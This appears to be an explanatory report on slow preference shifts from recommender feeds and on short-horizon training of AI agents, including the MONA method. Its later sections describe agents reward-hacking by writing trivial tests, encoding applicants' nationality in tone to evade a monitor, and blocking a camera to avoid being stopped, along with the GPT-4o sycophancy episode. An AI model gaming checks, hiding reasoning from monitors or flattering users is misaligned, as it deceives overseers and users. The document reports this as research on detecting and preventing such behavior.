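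A platform would have to rely on the network's estimates instead of users' true preferences. When the researchers trained recommenders that way, the network's estimated total for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. The estimate for the penalized version was still much higher, at 15.15. The method may therefore be better at comparing recommenders than at measuring the harm one would do, and an operator who set a fixed safety threshold could approve a recommender that shouldn't pass.

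The simulation was favorable to the method in other ways. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may lack this property. They also assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices, although the method still worked fairly well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

Choosing the standard is also difficult. Someone may be glad that a recommender introduced them to jazz, even though neither their old preferences nor random content would have led them to it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for systems that can change what people want. They found that each objective either could reward unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing might be the only acceptable choice.

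### Drift as a side effect and drift that training rewards

The myopic recommender changed its users even though its training did not reward it for doing so. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical paper on Meta's research site, describes how such drift can arise. It studies a standard recommender that predicts ratings from patterns shared across users and items. If people become more interested in the categories they see, and the recommender responds by showing them more of those categories, this can create an echo chamber.

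Some drift is a side effect, but when training rewards drift, a stronger learner is likely to find more ways to cause it. Both kinds occurred in the simulated news site. Users' interests shifted under every recommender because the simulation's rules made them shift, while the extra shift above 60% accuracy appeared only when an outer loop could reward it.

Which remedies will work depends on whether training rewards the recommender for changing people or the change is a side effect. A shorter horizon or context swapping can remove the reward, but it leaves the side effect in place. A penalty on preference shifts addresses both, but only as well as the platform can measure those shifts. To find out which is happening, a platform could compare two recommenders with the same short-term accuracy, only one of which is rewarded for what users do later. If both cause the same drift, the drift is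 a side effect. If the one rewarded for later behavior causes more, training is probably rewarding the drift.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

An experiment on a live platform tested how a recommender responds to data from a temporary change, which is one part of this process. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

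During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The increase continued for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos. Because the platform assigned users at random, there is good evidence that the campaign caused the increase.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the correction of an error in the recommender's estimates. It had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it rarely showed them celebrity videos and collected little data that could correct the mistake. A lender that refuses a creditworthy group has the same problem. The campaign supplied the missing data, as a round of exploratory lending would. Users responded to the celebrity videos, and the recommender learned from those responses and afterward showed them more related content.

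Changes in the users' feeds after the campaign fit this explanation. But the experiment compared users with and without the campaign, not recommenders with and without retraining, so the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the increase. Some users may also have developed a new taste for celebrity videos. That would be a preference shift instead of a discovery, and it could produce similar viewing records.

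The experiment shows that a one-week change can affect a live recommender's behavior for much longer, even when the people who made it wanted the opposite. It doesn't show that the recommender's training rewarded it for changing anyone's preferences. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender became better at predicting what people would watch, and people who had meant to go to sleep kept watching.

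## Experiments on whether feeds change their users, 2020–2026

The best evidence that a feed has caused a preference shift comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them later. Finding that users saw angrier posts, or that a post annoyed them as they read it, isn't enough to show that their preferences shifted.

Most of these experiments concern American politics. Many measure affective polarization, or hostility toward supporters of the opposing party. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). They report many results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

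### Turning off the algorithm at Facebook and Instagram

Academics and Meta jointly ran a group of experiments during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that moved a random sample of consenting users from the default ranking to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But surveys between two weeks and three months after the start found no significant effect on affective polarization.

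Other experiments on Meta's platforms removed most reshared posts, showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, or took away political ads. None detectably changed polarization. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that seeing less from like-minded sources did not reduce extreme attitudes, although researchers had predicted it would. This result counts against Pariser's filter bubble theory, which blames harm on one-sided exposure. The introduction to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarization.

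Research on YouTube reached similar conclusions. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas critics had earlier argued that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos. Experiments published in 2025 found that short-term exposure to one-sided YouTube recommendations had limited effects on polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) groups these experiments with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not apply to ordinary use. Short exposure is also a weak test of slow drift, as in the earlier worked example.

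### What people click on and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied the narrower question of how users rate the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selects for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the top ten from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

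The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the opposing party. All three differences had p-values below 0.001.

People valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests showed that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, at least, engagement was a poor guide to what users said they wanted. A 2026 study of 715 X users similarly found that posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them (Stanford, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, 2026).

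Ranking by stated preferences may not broaden users' outlooks. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by how much each user wanted to see them, anger and partisan hostility fell, mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might find more civil posts from opponents.

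Neither study measured a lasting change. A tweet can make someone feel worse about a party for a minute without affecting their opinion of it the next day.

### Re-ranking hostile political posts

To test for longer effects, researchers used browser extensions to reorder people's own feeds without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X for 1,256 people in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025). A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices.

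Participants saw their normal feeds for three days, and then the extension changed the treated groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed the flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiments ended, participants rated the opposing party again.

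People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly include zero, but the effects went in opposite directions, as hypothesized. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, but Piccardi and colleagues found no such difference in the final survey.

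The researchers equate the changes in warmth with at least three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This gives an idea of the effect's size, but it compares attitudes a day after a one-week experiment with a change that has lasted decades. The experiment can't show whether the extra warmth survived another week of normal use.

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment with 9,386 people, who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the normal ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. These included promoting compassionate or well-reasoned posts, demoting toxic ones, and adding news from reliable sources.

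Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05), enough to move someone by about one percentile. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. All five estimates were in the same direction, but only two were significant individually. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy between groups or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

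The effect was probably smaller than if a platform had made the change itself, because the extension didn't work on phones. Stray and colleagues suspect that six months was long enough for users to finish adapting, since industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust fully to extra ads. The last survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so it couldn't test whether the effect would outlast them.

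### Switching X's algorithm on

The experiments at Meta took the algorithm away from people who already used it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, recorded which feed they were using, and randomly assigned them to one of the two. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

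This created two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm.

Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved an index of opinions on policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off reduced engagement by 0.06 SD (−0.12 to 0.01) and had no significant effect on any political attitude. Neither switch changed an index of partisanship and affective polarization.

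The averages for three of the survey's topics make the pattern easier to see.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Chose Republican policy priorities | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Had a negative view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
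| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The group that stayed on the chronological feed gave different answers from the other groups, whose answers were similar. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm answered much like people who had been using it all along. The effect may happen quickly and then level off, which would count against the idea of a drift that keeps growing for years. But the comparisons are randomized only within the first two rows and within the last two. People had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the resemblance between newcomers and established users could be a coincidence.

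The effect seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test differences between such groups reliably.

### Why the effect might last

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one, while the increase in liberal posts was much smaller. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, whose share was 11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed.

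Among the 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect, switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD, interval 0.05 to 0.32). Those accounts would still appear if people switched back to a chronological feed. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, the researchers found that the share of posts from conservative accounts there would be 9.0 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5). Milli and colleagues had warned in 2023 that ranking could gradually change the chronological feed in this way, but their own study couldn't test it.

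Switching off X's algorithm did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed. If the algorithm had led them to follow certain activists months earlier, they kept following those activists, which would explain why their opinions stayed the same.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test its final step, which would have required switching the algorithm on and then off for the same users and surveying them again. The evidence for persistence instead combines newcomers to the algorithm, whose opinions changed, with established users, whose opinions didn't change back. These groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't observe. People who choose a chronological feed, for example, may want more control over what they read and may react more strongly to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for age, education and other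 known differences, but they acknowledge that personality could still matter.

Following a new account is a lasting choice that the feed helped cause, so it fits the definition of a preference shift, but it doesn't prove that the person's underlying tastes changed. Someone who already liked conservative commentary may have discovered more of it, as some viewers of the sleep campaign may have discovered celebrity videos. The change in opinions is better evidence of influence, though those opinions might fade if the new accounts disappeared from the feed.

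### What a removal test can miss

Suppose an algorithm has already moved its users' opinions by 0.12 SD, and the shift has stopped growing. Researchers turn the algorithm off for a random half of the users and survey everyone seven weeks later. The difference between the groups is only the part of the shift that has faded by then. The table gives that difference for several rates of fading, and the number of people needed in each group for the difference to be two standard errors from zero.

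| Share of the remaining shift that fades each week | Difference after seven weeks | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.119 SD | about 560 |
| 10% | 0.063 SD | about 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.008 SD | about 120,000 |
| none | 0 | no number is enough |

A removal test can therefore show no change either because the algorithm never had an effect or because the effect lasts. If people have already followed new accounts or formed firm opinions, removing the algorithm doesn't undo that.

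The switch-off experiment on X was three times as large as the switch-on one, so a small sample alone doesn't explain its null result. Its estimate for the opinion index was 0.02 SD in the conservative direction, and the reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If the algorithm had earlier moved these users by 0.12 SD, at most about a quarter of that shift could have faded in seven weeks.

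This reopens the question of whether Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had changed opinions before 2020, but it doesn't answer it, because the null results on those platforms are equally compatible with no effect. The X experiment offers little support for a hidden effect on affective polarization, which didn't change even when the researchers switched the algorithm on. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

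The Meta experiments are still useful for policy. They suggest that a law requiring Facebook to offer everyone a chronological feed in 2020 wouldn't have made existing users noticeably less polarized within three months.

Asking people to leave a platform is a stronger test, because it also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, deactivation in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, though the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand. Because deactivation also removes friends, groups and ads, these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking.

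### Whether optimizing engagement is the cause

X's algorithm adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, reorders the rest, favors activists and demotes news organizations. The experiment tested these changes together against a chronological feed, so it can't show which of them changed people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, by then Elon Musk. However, they cite an earlier study that found right-wing content already had an advantage in the algorithmic feed Twitter introduced in 2016.

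Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the result arose because the algorithm promoted whatever attracted attention, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. The posts it selected did average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

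Two findings complicate this account. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings together increased active time on X by 0.32 minutes a day but reduced it on Facebook and Reddit. If X's feed had been showing these people whatever kept them there longest, replacing it should have reduced their time on the site.

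An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking by engagement. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

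Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more afterward. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the opposing party, but their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly from the other groups'. This is good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see and how hostile they think others are. It doesn't show that the ranking changed users' own political opinions. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to other platforms.

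*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement in a personalized ranking increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. The researchers tested engagement rewards and personalization together, so the result can't be attributed to engagement rewards alone.

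### Which claims hold up

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Engagement ranking shows people angrier political content than a chronological feed | Supported on Twitter and Bluesky |
| Changing a feed can change attitudes within weeks or months | Supported on X for political opinions, and in re-ranking experiments for hostility between parties, though the effects are small |
| An algorithm can change whom people choose to follow | Supported on X |
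| Any ranking algorithm quickly makes its users more partisan or hostile | Contradicted by the switch-on experiment on X |
| Switching to a chronological feed quickly reverses an algorithm's influence | Contradicted for opinions on X, if the algorithm had influenced its established users |
| Opinions stay changed after both the algorithm and the accounts it promoted are gone | Untested |
| Small shifts build up over several years | Untested |
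| Optimizing engagement, as distinct from a platform's other choices, causes lasting changes in opinion | Untested |

These experiments did not test whether a feed's influence keeps growing with longer use, which is the claim most relevant to slow harm. The longest experiment lasted six months, and its effect was no larger than those of much shorter ones. But the experiments used different feeds and measures, so comparing them can't show whether influence levels off. Nearly all the participants were American adults who had used social media for some time, and they were answering questions about politics. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a feed affects the tastes of a 14-year-old opening a first account.

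### What a multi-year test would need

A multi-year experiment should begin when people open their accounts, before any algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Facebook already does this for its ad holdout, so it is technically possible. One group would use the ranked feed throughout, and another the chronological feed. A third would start with the ranked feed and switch to the chronological one after a year, and a fourth would do the reverse. Researchers would need to keep surveying everyone for at least a year after the switch to see whether any effects fade.

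To test whether followed accounts maintain the shift in opinion, the platform could also hide the accounts that some users had added while the algorithm was on. Those users' opinions would move back if the accounts were maintaining the shift, and would otherwise show that the feed had caused a change that persists without the feed or those accounts.

To isolate the effect of optimizing for engagement, an experiment would have to compare two ranked feeds that draw from the same posts and differ only in what they optimize, such as predicted comments versus users' own ratings. The platform would have to keep the rest of the ranking fixed or record every change. The experiment should also assign some entire language communities to one feed or the other, to capture how publishers and politicians respond and to limit sharing between groups.

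Keeping track of participants may be the hardest part of a longer study. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, a few months later. A study that lost 10% of its remaining participants every two months would have only 15% left after three years, so it would need about 3,700 people per group at the start to finish with 560. Researchers would also have to survey people who had left the platform, since a feed may drive away the users it angers most.

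## Short-horizon AI assistants and agents, 2018–2026

Agents are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a short horizon as a safeguard against agents pursuing something their designers didn't intend. Deceiving a supervisor or gaining access to more computers usually takes effort first and brings reward later. Training that gives an agent no credit for later reward doesn't reinforce the first steps of such a scheme.

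### The case for myopic agents

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues considered myopic reinforcement learning as one way to make agents follow their users' intentions. Myopic agents might be less prone to unwanted behaviors such as disabling the systems that monitor them or preventing people from switching them off, because such behaviors may take several steps to pay off.

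In these methods, a person scores each action as the agent takes it. Someone who can't do a backflip can still teach an agent to do one by rewarding the movements that lead toward it. But the person has to judge which early actions will help later, a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the algorithm. Relying on the person's judgment limits how inventive the agent can be. It also makes the user responsible for preventing long-term harm, though someone who rates one reply at a time can't easily see an effect that takes a year to build up.

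In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the argument to power. He suggests that a myopic agent is more likely than a long-horizon one to give up a kind of power once it has finished using it. He also doubts that developers will stick to short horizons, because people and institutions have long-term objectives and will want AI systems to work on them, for example by running factories. Training on tasks with many steps will also probably produce long-horizon agents by default. But he notes that myopia is a fairly coarse property, which may make it easier to produce and check than other properties.

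His later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), considers an agent that wants only the reward from its current episode, meaning one complete attempt at a training task. Such an agent should be less ambitious than one whose goals have no time limit, but this is less reassuring the longer the episodes are. Carlsmith adds that anyone relying on a time limit in an agent's goals needs to make sure it holds. Krueger and colleagues had already shown that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee this.

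### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the protection while still training agents for long tasks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of adding up present and later rewards, MONA chooses the action a in situation s that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. The agent can therefore learn the first step of a long project, but only if the overseer can see why that step is useful.

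The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish hacks that work in a single step from those that need several. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, because these never enter the quantity it maximizes. But it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win immediate approval. MONA therefore can't prevent sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when a single flattering reply can earn a high rating.

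### The test-writing experiment

In the paper's clearest demonstration, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, which solves short programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output, and then writes a program that should pass them. A second copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but it isn't told to consider how well the tests cover the problem. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score counts for a tenth as much as the program score.

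Suppose an agent could write either thorough or trivial tests, and both sets would be equally correct and get full marks, a score of 0.1. Its program would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training adds the scores for both steps, giving 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the first step only for its own score, which is 0.1 either way.

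Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it repeated a test whose list was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward, whereas the MONA agent sorted the list. Ordinary training achieved the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training.

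The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement in training by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this artificial setup affected how the agents explored.

The equal scores in the example above don't explain why a MONA agent doesn't write trivial tests, since they score as well as thorough ones. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that training doesn't push the agent toward trivial tests, and that the rating model probably favored more comprehensive ones despite its instructions. The team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. Lindner defended the rating model as a realistic stand-in for people, who would also find ten identical tests odd. That defense is reasonable for a scheme whose preparations look strange, but it helps less with a small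 harm that looks like good service.

### Why approval can't depend on results

A second experiment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

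The ordinary agent scored higher than 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and to use that tone in its decision. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training and did not learn concealment from the penalty.

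The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues passed the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the outcome as approval, instead of asking a model whether the summary looked good. The agent again learned to encode nationality, now to steer the copy. The researchers conclude that an overseer should judge whether an action seems likely to help, without observing its results.

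This is a problem for slow harms, which people usually discover by observing what happened. One way around it is for overseers to learn from other people's experience. An overseer can use a study of how flattery affected last year's users when rating a reply today, without making the rating depend on how this reply affects this user.

### What MONA costs and how well it has held up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behavior if the overseer's estimates are perfect. If the estimates are based on the results expected from an expert, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Real overseers will miss some good plans. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players at first took for a blunder. MONA would probably never have taught that move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against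 training existing systems with MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in other ways.

One experiment tested the trade-off in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If it blocks the camera with a box first, it can push in two boxes and earn twice the reward. With a longer optimization horizon, the agent completed the task more reliably but also blocked the camera more often. When approval was noisier, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A longer horizon was safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer wouldn't normally know how many steps an undiscovered hack requires.

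MONA training also made an agent unlearn a bad habit it started with, blocking the camera every time. Still, a short horizon gives no general guarantee. The paper constructs a case in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent loses 91, because the two-step agent finds a tempting path that the one-step agent overlooks.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, later replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. Heath first checked the original team's released results. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then trained models to predict good and bad behavior and used their predictions as approval. The best agent trained with this approval also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

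That is weak evidence about safety, because the agent mostly failed at its task. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has had little chance to learn a more complicated trick. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and describes the runs as pilots and attributes the low score to too little training. It is still unknown whether a learned overseer can support both good performance and safety.

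In 2020, before MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised another objection, that approval can itself reward a bad long-term plan. In Filan's version, an AI system writes a book. A reader approves the first paragraph after imagining how the book will continue, without realizing that it will turn into propaganda for AI. Training has then rewarded the first step of a harmful plan, even though it considered only that step. Lindner argues that such a plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as a plan the overseer understands, and that most schemes an agent finds by chance won't.

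### A small cost that never ends

One-step decisions can add up to a loss even without scheming or deception. Suppose an action gains 1 point now but loses 0.03 points at every later step. A one-step agent always takes it, because it compares only the immediate gain of 1 with the gain of 0 from not acting. After 34 actions, the losses from earlier actions total 1.02 points per step, more than the next action gains.

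| Step | Gain minus costs carried over | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | +0.61 | 11.27 |
| 34 | +0.01 | 17.17 |
| 35 | −0.02 | 17.15 |
| 67 | −0.98 | 0.67 |
| 68 | −1.01 | −0.34 |
| 100 | −1.97 | −48.50 |

The running total turns negative at step 68, but the agent still has no reason to stop, because the harm from its earlier actions continues whatever it does and the next action still adds 1.

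Stopping an agent also looks like a mistake at first. If an operator switches off one agent after step 34 and leaves an identical one running, the stopped agent keeps losing 1.02 points a step with no new gains. Its running total stays below the other agent's until step 102, so a comparison 60 steps after the switch-off would make leaving the agent on look better.

The example assumes that the loss from each action never fades. If it shrank by 10% a step, one action would lose only 0.3 points in total and would always be worth taking. As with the drifting tastes in the earlier example, the outcome depends on the recovery rate.

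### Why planners sometimes do better by looking less far ahead

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily prevent slow harms, because long forecasts can be badly wrong. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that learn a model of the world from limited data and then plan with it. They separated the discount factor that measures the plan's true value, γ*, from the one the agent uses while planning, γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from planning this way is, with high probability, no more than

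(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2E / (1 − γ)²

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second is the loss from errors in the learned model. E shrinks as data accumulate and grows with the number of different plans that could be optimal. If γ* is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the multiplier on E from 20,000 to 200 but raises the first term from 0 to 90. No plan can lose more than 100 in this case, so the formula is too loose to use for choosing a horizon, but it shows why an intermediate γ is often best.

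A shorter horizon helps prevent overfitting, as a simpler formula does when fitting a curve to a few points. With γ = 0 and no ties between rewards, only the plan that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal. A world with ten situations and two possible actions in each has 1,024 plans, and with a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be optimal. Choosing among so many plans with little data makes it easier to pick one that fits random errors in the model. In simulations of 1,000 random worlds of this size, Jiang and colleagues found that the best planning horizon could be shorter than the true one and that it grew longer with more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the number of possibly optimal plans seems to grow gradually with the horizon, which makes the horizon a practical setting to adjust.

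But Jiang and colleagues judged every plan by its long-run value. Their result supports planning over a short period when the model is poor, but it doesn't imply that later effects are small. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the action in the earlier example is worth 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 points, so the agent takes it every time. It would still take the action at γ = 0.97, but not at γ = 0.98. An engineer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 to avoid modeling errors also removes the agent's incentive to avoid the slow harm.

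The horizon could instead vary with the quality of the forecast. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how wrong its model tends to be in each situation and plans less far ahead where the errors are larger. The agent learned faster than the methods it was compared with. But such an agent would probably plan least far ahead where the risk is slow harm to people, because a year of someone's habits is much harder to predict than the next move in a simulated world.

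### Keeping a rough estimate of the long run

An agent may not need to predict which step will go badly or which person will suffer to avoid a slow loss. In the 0.03 example with 100 steps left, the action's later losses total 3 points, but the agent only has to know that they exceed 1. An estimate of 1.5 would be half the true figure and still lead to the right decision.

A developer can therefore account for an action's long-run effects in a one-step decision by attaching a penalty to the action. If the agent loses 3 points whenever it takes the action, it will decline without planning ahead. MONA's approval works this way when the overseer's estimates are good. The options differ in who estimates the penalty and how.

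Case-by-case approval is the most flexible. An overseer can object to an action that nobody anticipated, and can allow flattery in a birthday poem while discouraging it in a business plan. But the overseer has to recognize the effect. In the example, each action does 0.03 of harm at any one step, too little for a person watching a single conversation to notice.

Because a fixed penalty applies in every case, it can account for a harm that is invisible in any single one. It works only for effects that someone has thought of and can measure. For example, if developers penalize compliments, an agent may learn to agree with users' opinions instead.

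Monitoring a whole population can supply the missing number. If people's results vary from one step to the next with a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.03 between two groups at two standard errors takes about 8,900 people in each. A large service has that many users and could keep a holdout group, as Facebook did for ads. However, the harm must occur before anyone can measure it this way. An early surrogate measure is safe to use only if it captures the slow effect.

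These methods work better together. Monitoring can estimate the average harm, people can review the estimate and set a penalty, and overseers can handle the cases the penalty misses. Because people set the penalty in advance, it doesn't change with what the agent does to a particular user. If the monitored outcome is instead fed straight into training, the agent again gains from influencing later results, including the measurement itself. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they let outcomes determine approval, and the outer loops that Krueger and colleagues tested had a similar effect.

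### Training assistants on immediate approval

Chatbots are a useful test of these ideas because developers commonly train them on people's ratings of individual replies. People give these ratings immediately, but a reply may take months to affect someone's judgment or friendships.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

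The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and A/B test results instead. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

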